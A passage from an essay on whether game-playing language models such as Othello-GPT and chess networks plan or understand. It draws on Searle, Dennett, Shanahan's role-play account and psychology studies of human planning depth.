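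Searle's claim that symbols have only the meaning people attach to them is also harder to apply to a trained network. No programmer decided which activations in Othello-GPT would stand for the disc on E5. Researchers had to discover this, and their labels could be wrong, since "black" and "white" fitted the activations much less well than "mine" and "yours". Searle thought neural networks changed nothing, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network can. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks networks have extra computing power, but it doesn't address how the network's record of the board got its content.

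The deeper disagreement is over Searle's premise that syntax, the manipulation of symbols by their form, is not sufficient for meaning. His reasoning depends on it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Dennett wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that in 1987 he had shown all three premises of the argument to be false, and that Searle had simply declared his points irrelevant. Experiments on Othello-GPT can't settle this disagreement, since both sides could accept every result.

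### What a next-token predictor knows

Murray Shanahan, who works on AI at Imperial College London, has a more practical worry about such words. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares Bob, a person, with BOT, a simple program built on a language model. Both answer "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who knows, and change his mind, whereas the model inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next. We may say that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't literally know where Burundi is.

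He doesn't want to ban the intentional stance. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and this is harmless because nobody tries to reason with the phone. Describing language models this way is riskier because their output is so much like a person's that people forget they are using shorthand.

Othello is a favourable case for the network because the list of moves completely determines the board. A network can therefore track the discs correctly from the moves alone, whereas Burundi's location is a fact about the world outside the text. Shanahan also writes that, to fully trust reasoning by a language model alone, we would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism that is faithful to logic. The experiments that edit the board record are a small step towards this, since they show that the predicted moves follow from the recorded discs according to the rules.

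In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski compare calling a model only a next-token predictor with the even more reductive description of it as a mere number cruncher. Calling it only a number cruncher leaves out the fact that training rewarded it for predicting tokens, and they think calling it only a next-token predictor is too reductive in the same way. One can extend their point about training to games. If reinforcement learning has rewarded a model for winning, then "it predicts the next token" leaves out what the training selected for.

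In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) agrees that some of his earlier wording was misleading. He explains that he was asking when it is appropriate to use a word such as "belief", and never meant to say what language models fundamentally are or aren't. His answer depends on the system. The word is out of place for a bare network, which does nothing until a larger program runs it, but it fits better as the system gains abilities such as processing images, retrieving web pages or controlling a robot. His standard example of belief is a person who checks whether a pot is full of water and then acts on what they find.

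Language models in games also differ in what they can check. Othello-GPT receives a list of moves and can't check anything. In *LLM Chess*, a model could retrieve the current board before moving, and in ARC-AGI-3, a model has to try each action to find out what it does. By Shanahan's standard, it is more natural to say that the models in these two settings have beliefs about the game than to say so of Othello-GPT.

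### The network, the character or the system

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests a way to keep words like "wants" without applying them to the network. It describes a chatbot as playing a character. The text at the start of a conversation establishes the character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character would. The character can have goals, as a character in a novel can, even though the network that produces it has none.

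They compare the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose a chatbot "thinks of" an object in a game of twenty questions. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Unless the chatbot wrote down an object at the start, it never chose one, and its earlier answers only narrowed the range of objects it could name.

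Karvonen's chess network fits this description well. Each move narrows the range of players who could have produced the game so far, and raising the network's estimate of the players' skill changes the character it imitates.

Role play sounds similar to thomastjeffery's "it plays plays", and both describe the network as producing a performance. But an actor in a play has a script, while Karvonen's network soon departed from the games it was trained on and had to respond to whatever its opponent did next. The result is also real, since a checkmate delivered in character still ends the game. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that can send email or use a bank account, where a chatbot playing a role can still spend real money.

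The twenty-questions example also suggests a check on claims about plans. Suppose a model makes a chess move without writing anything first, then explains that it was preparing an attack on the king. If it names a different plan each time the researcher regenerates the explanation, the explanation is poor evidence that it had a plan when it moved. Getting the same answer every time would be weak evidence that it did, because the position might allow only one plausible explanation. Finding the plan in the model's activations before the move, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude's rhyme, would be far stronger evidence.

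Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models that have had no further training after learning to predict text. They say that reinforcement learning may blur the line between the network and its characters, and training a model to win does seem to do this. If the model tries to win no matter which character it is prompted to play, that tendency belongs to the network as much as to any character.

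The word "player" best fits the whole system, in the ordinary sense in which a chess program is a player. The system includes the rule for picking a move and any written notes or checks on legality, and it produces the moves and earns the rating. The network only gives probabilities, and a program could use the probabilities from the predictor of 60% blockers to lose, by always picking one of the least likely moves. The character helps to explain why the moves are strong or weak, but it has no abilities beyond what the network can compute. If the system includes a separate search program, which part does the planning is a further question.

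### How people play

The critic's argument also assumes that a person who has modelled Othello can use the model to strategize. People can, but psychologists have long disagreed about how much of their skill comes from looking ahead. Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973) belongs to a line of research that tests skill by having players reconstruct positions from memory. The chunking theory, which grew out of this work, is that experts store familiar groups of pieces in long-term memory. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, these chunks contain three or four pieces and are linked with typical moves. A strong player who recognizes a chunk may find a good move with little search.

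Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured both abilities in a simpler game, where players try to get four in a row on a 4×9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by patterns, such as three in a row with a gap, and searches the most promising continuations. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. They estimated planning depth as the length of the best line the model finds, counting both players' moves.

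Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their Elo rating rose by 90 points in total. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning, 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, and none to better judgement of what patterns are worth. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games.

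The estimated depths were mostly between four and six moves, more than participants said they looked ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves are only loosely planned. They also note that the estimates are lower with a version of the model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. The model also predicted how long people took and where they looked, so the evidence that they search doesn't come only from their moves. In a separate test, stronger players reconstructed the relevant patterns more accurately. The researchers suggest that recognizing patterns faster leaves more time for search, so the two explanations of expertise may be partly the same.

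These people had time to practise. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people who had only just read the rules. They had 302 participants play 40 unfamiliar board games and noughts and crosses, only once each, for a total of 9,892 moves. The researchers compared three models of how people chose:

| Model | How it chooses | Share of games where it fitted best |
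|---|---|---|
| Random | Any legal move | About 10% for these two models together |
| Expert | Looks about five moves ahead and scores positions in more detail | (included above) |
| Intuitive | Looks one move ahead and favours moves that help its own line or block the opponent's | About 90% |

The expert and intuitive models differ in more than search depth, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that beginners look only one move ahead. But when Collins and colleagues asked other people to judge how fair a game would be before playing it, a version of the intuitive model with deeper search fitted their judgements less well than the original. All the games resembled noughts and crosses, and the intuitive model did worse on unusual ones, such as games in which completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, models with deeper search did about as well as the intuitive model.

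A player of this kind would find the block in the familiar position without picturing O's reply, because blocking a line counts in a move's favour. So people and networks differ partly in degree. Both rely on patterns and miss things, and a beginner who knows the rules may look fewer moves ahead than Leela does in a single pass.

Other differences are differences in kind. The beginners were trying to win, however briefly they thought, but the Othello network trained on random games was not, and it still would not be if it looked further ahead. (This contrast doesn't extend to all language models, since one can tell a general model to win.) People also have something to gain from playing, such as enjoyment. When Collins and colleagues let players offer draws, those who received an offer were more inclined to keep playing if the game was one that people found fun. Someone could train a language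 model to refuse draws in the same positions, but its refusals would not be evidence that it was enjoying the game.

### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to credit a system with abilities it lacks because its output resembles a person's. In the study by van Opheusden and colleagues, observers who knew the game could tell clips of people's play from clips of the computer model's only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If moves alone are such poor evidence of who is playing, they are also poor evidence of how the player chose them. Someone who makes this error may rely on a plan that the system never made, or assume that a model which explains a move well could find the next one.

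The opposite error is to deny that a system has an ability because it is not a person. Someone who took the language models' losses to Maia-1100 in *ChessArena* as proof of what such models are inherently like would have been surprised by the ratings of newer ones. This error can also be harder to correct. A person who thinks a model can plan will notice when it loses, but if "planning" is defined as something only people do, no result could count against the denial.

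*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) avoids both errors in a different field. It finds little reason to take seriously what chatbots write about their own consciousness, but holds that they are surely more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that stitch together fragments of their training text.

A report on a game-playing model can avoid both errors by naming the system and its training, describing what it did under which conditions, and stating separately what anyone knows about how it chose. Some common statements would then change as follows:

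| Loose statement | Plainer report |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT understands the board and plays to win. | A network trained on random legal games carries a record of the board. Changing a disc in the record changes the moves it predicts. Nothing in its training favoured winning. |
| Language models can't play chess, they only imitate players. | GPT-6 Astra, with written reasoning, has a rating of about 2000 on one scale. Nobody outside the company has examined how it chooses its moves. |
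| The model knew the right button but was too greedy to press it. | The model wrote a correct calculation and then usually chose the best button among those it had already tried. |

The plainer versions are longer, and nobody needs to use them all the time. It is fine to say that a program "wants" to trade queens if this helps an opponent predict its moves. The shorthand causes trouble when someone uses it as a premise, for example by arguing that a model must have compared several moves because it wanted to win.

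It would be equally wrong to infer that a system is conscious or has moral status because it can plan. Dennett set both questions aside when he described chess computers in terms of beliefs and goals. Searle denied that Deep Blue was conscious, although it searched far more positions than Kasparov could, and few of his opponents would cite that search as evidence that it was. Nor does an inability to plan show that something lacks consciousness or moral status. A newborn baby can't plan a move in noughts and crosses, but hardly anyone would doubt for that reason that it can feel pain.
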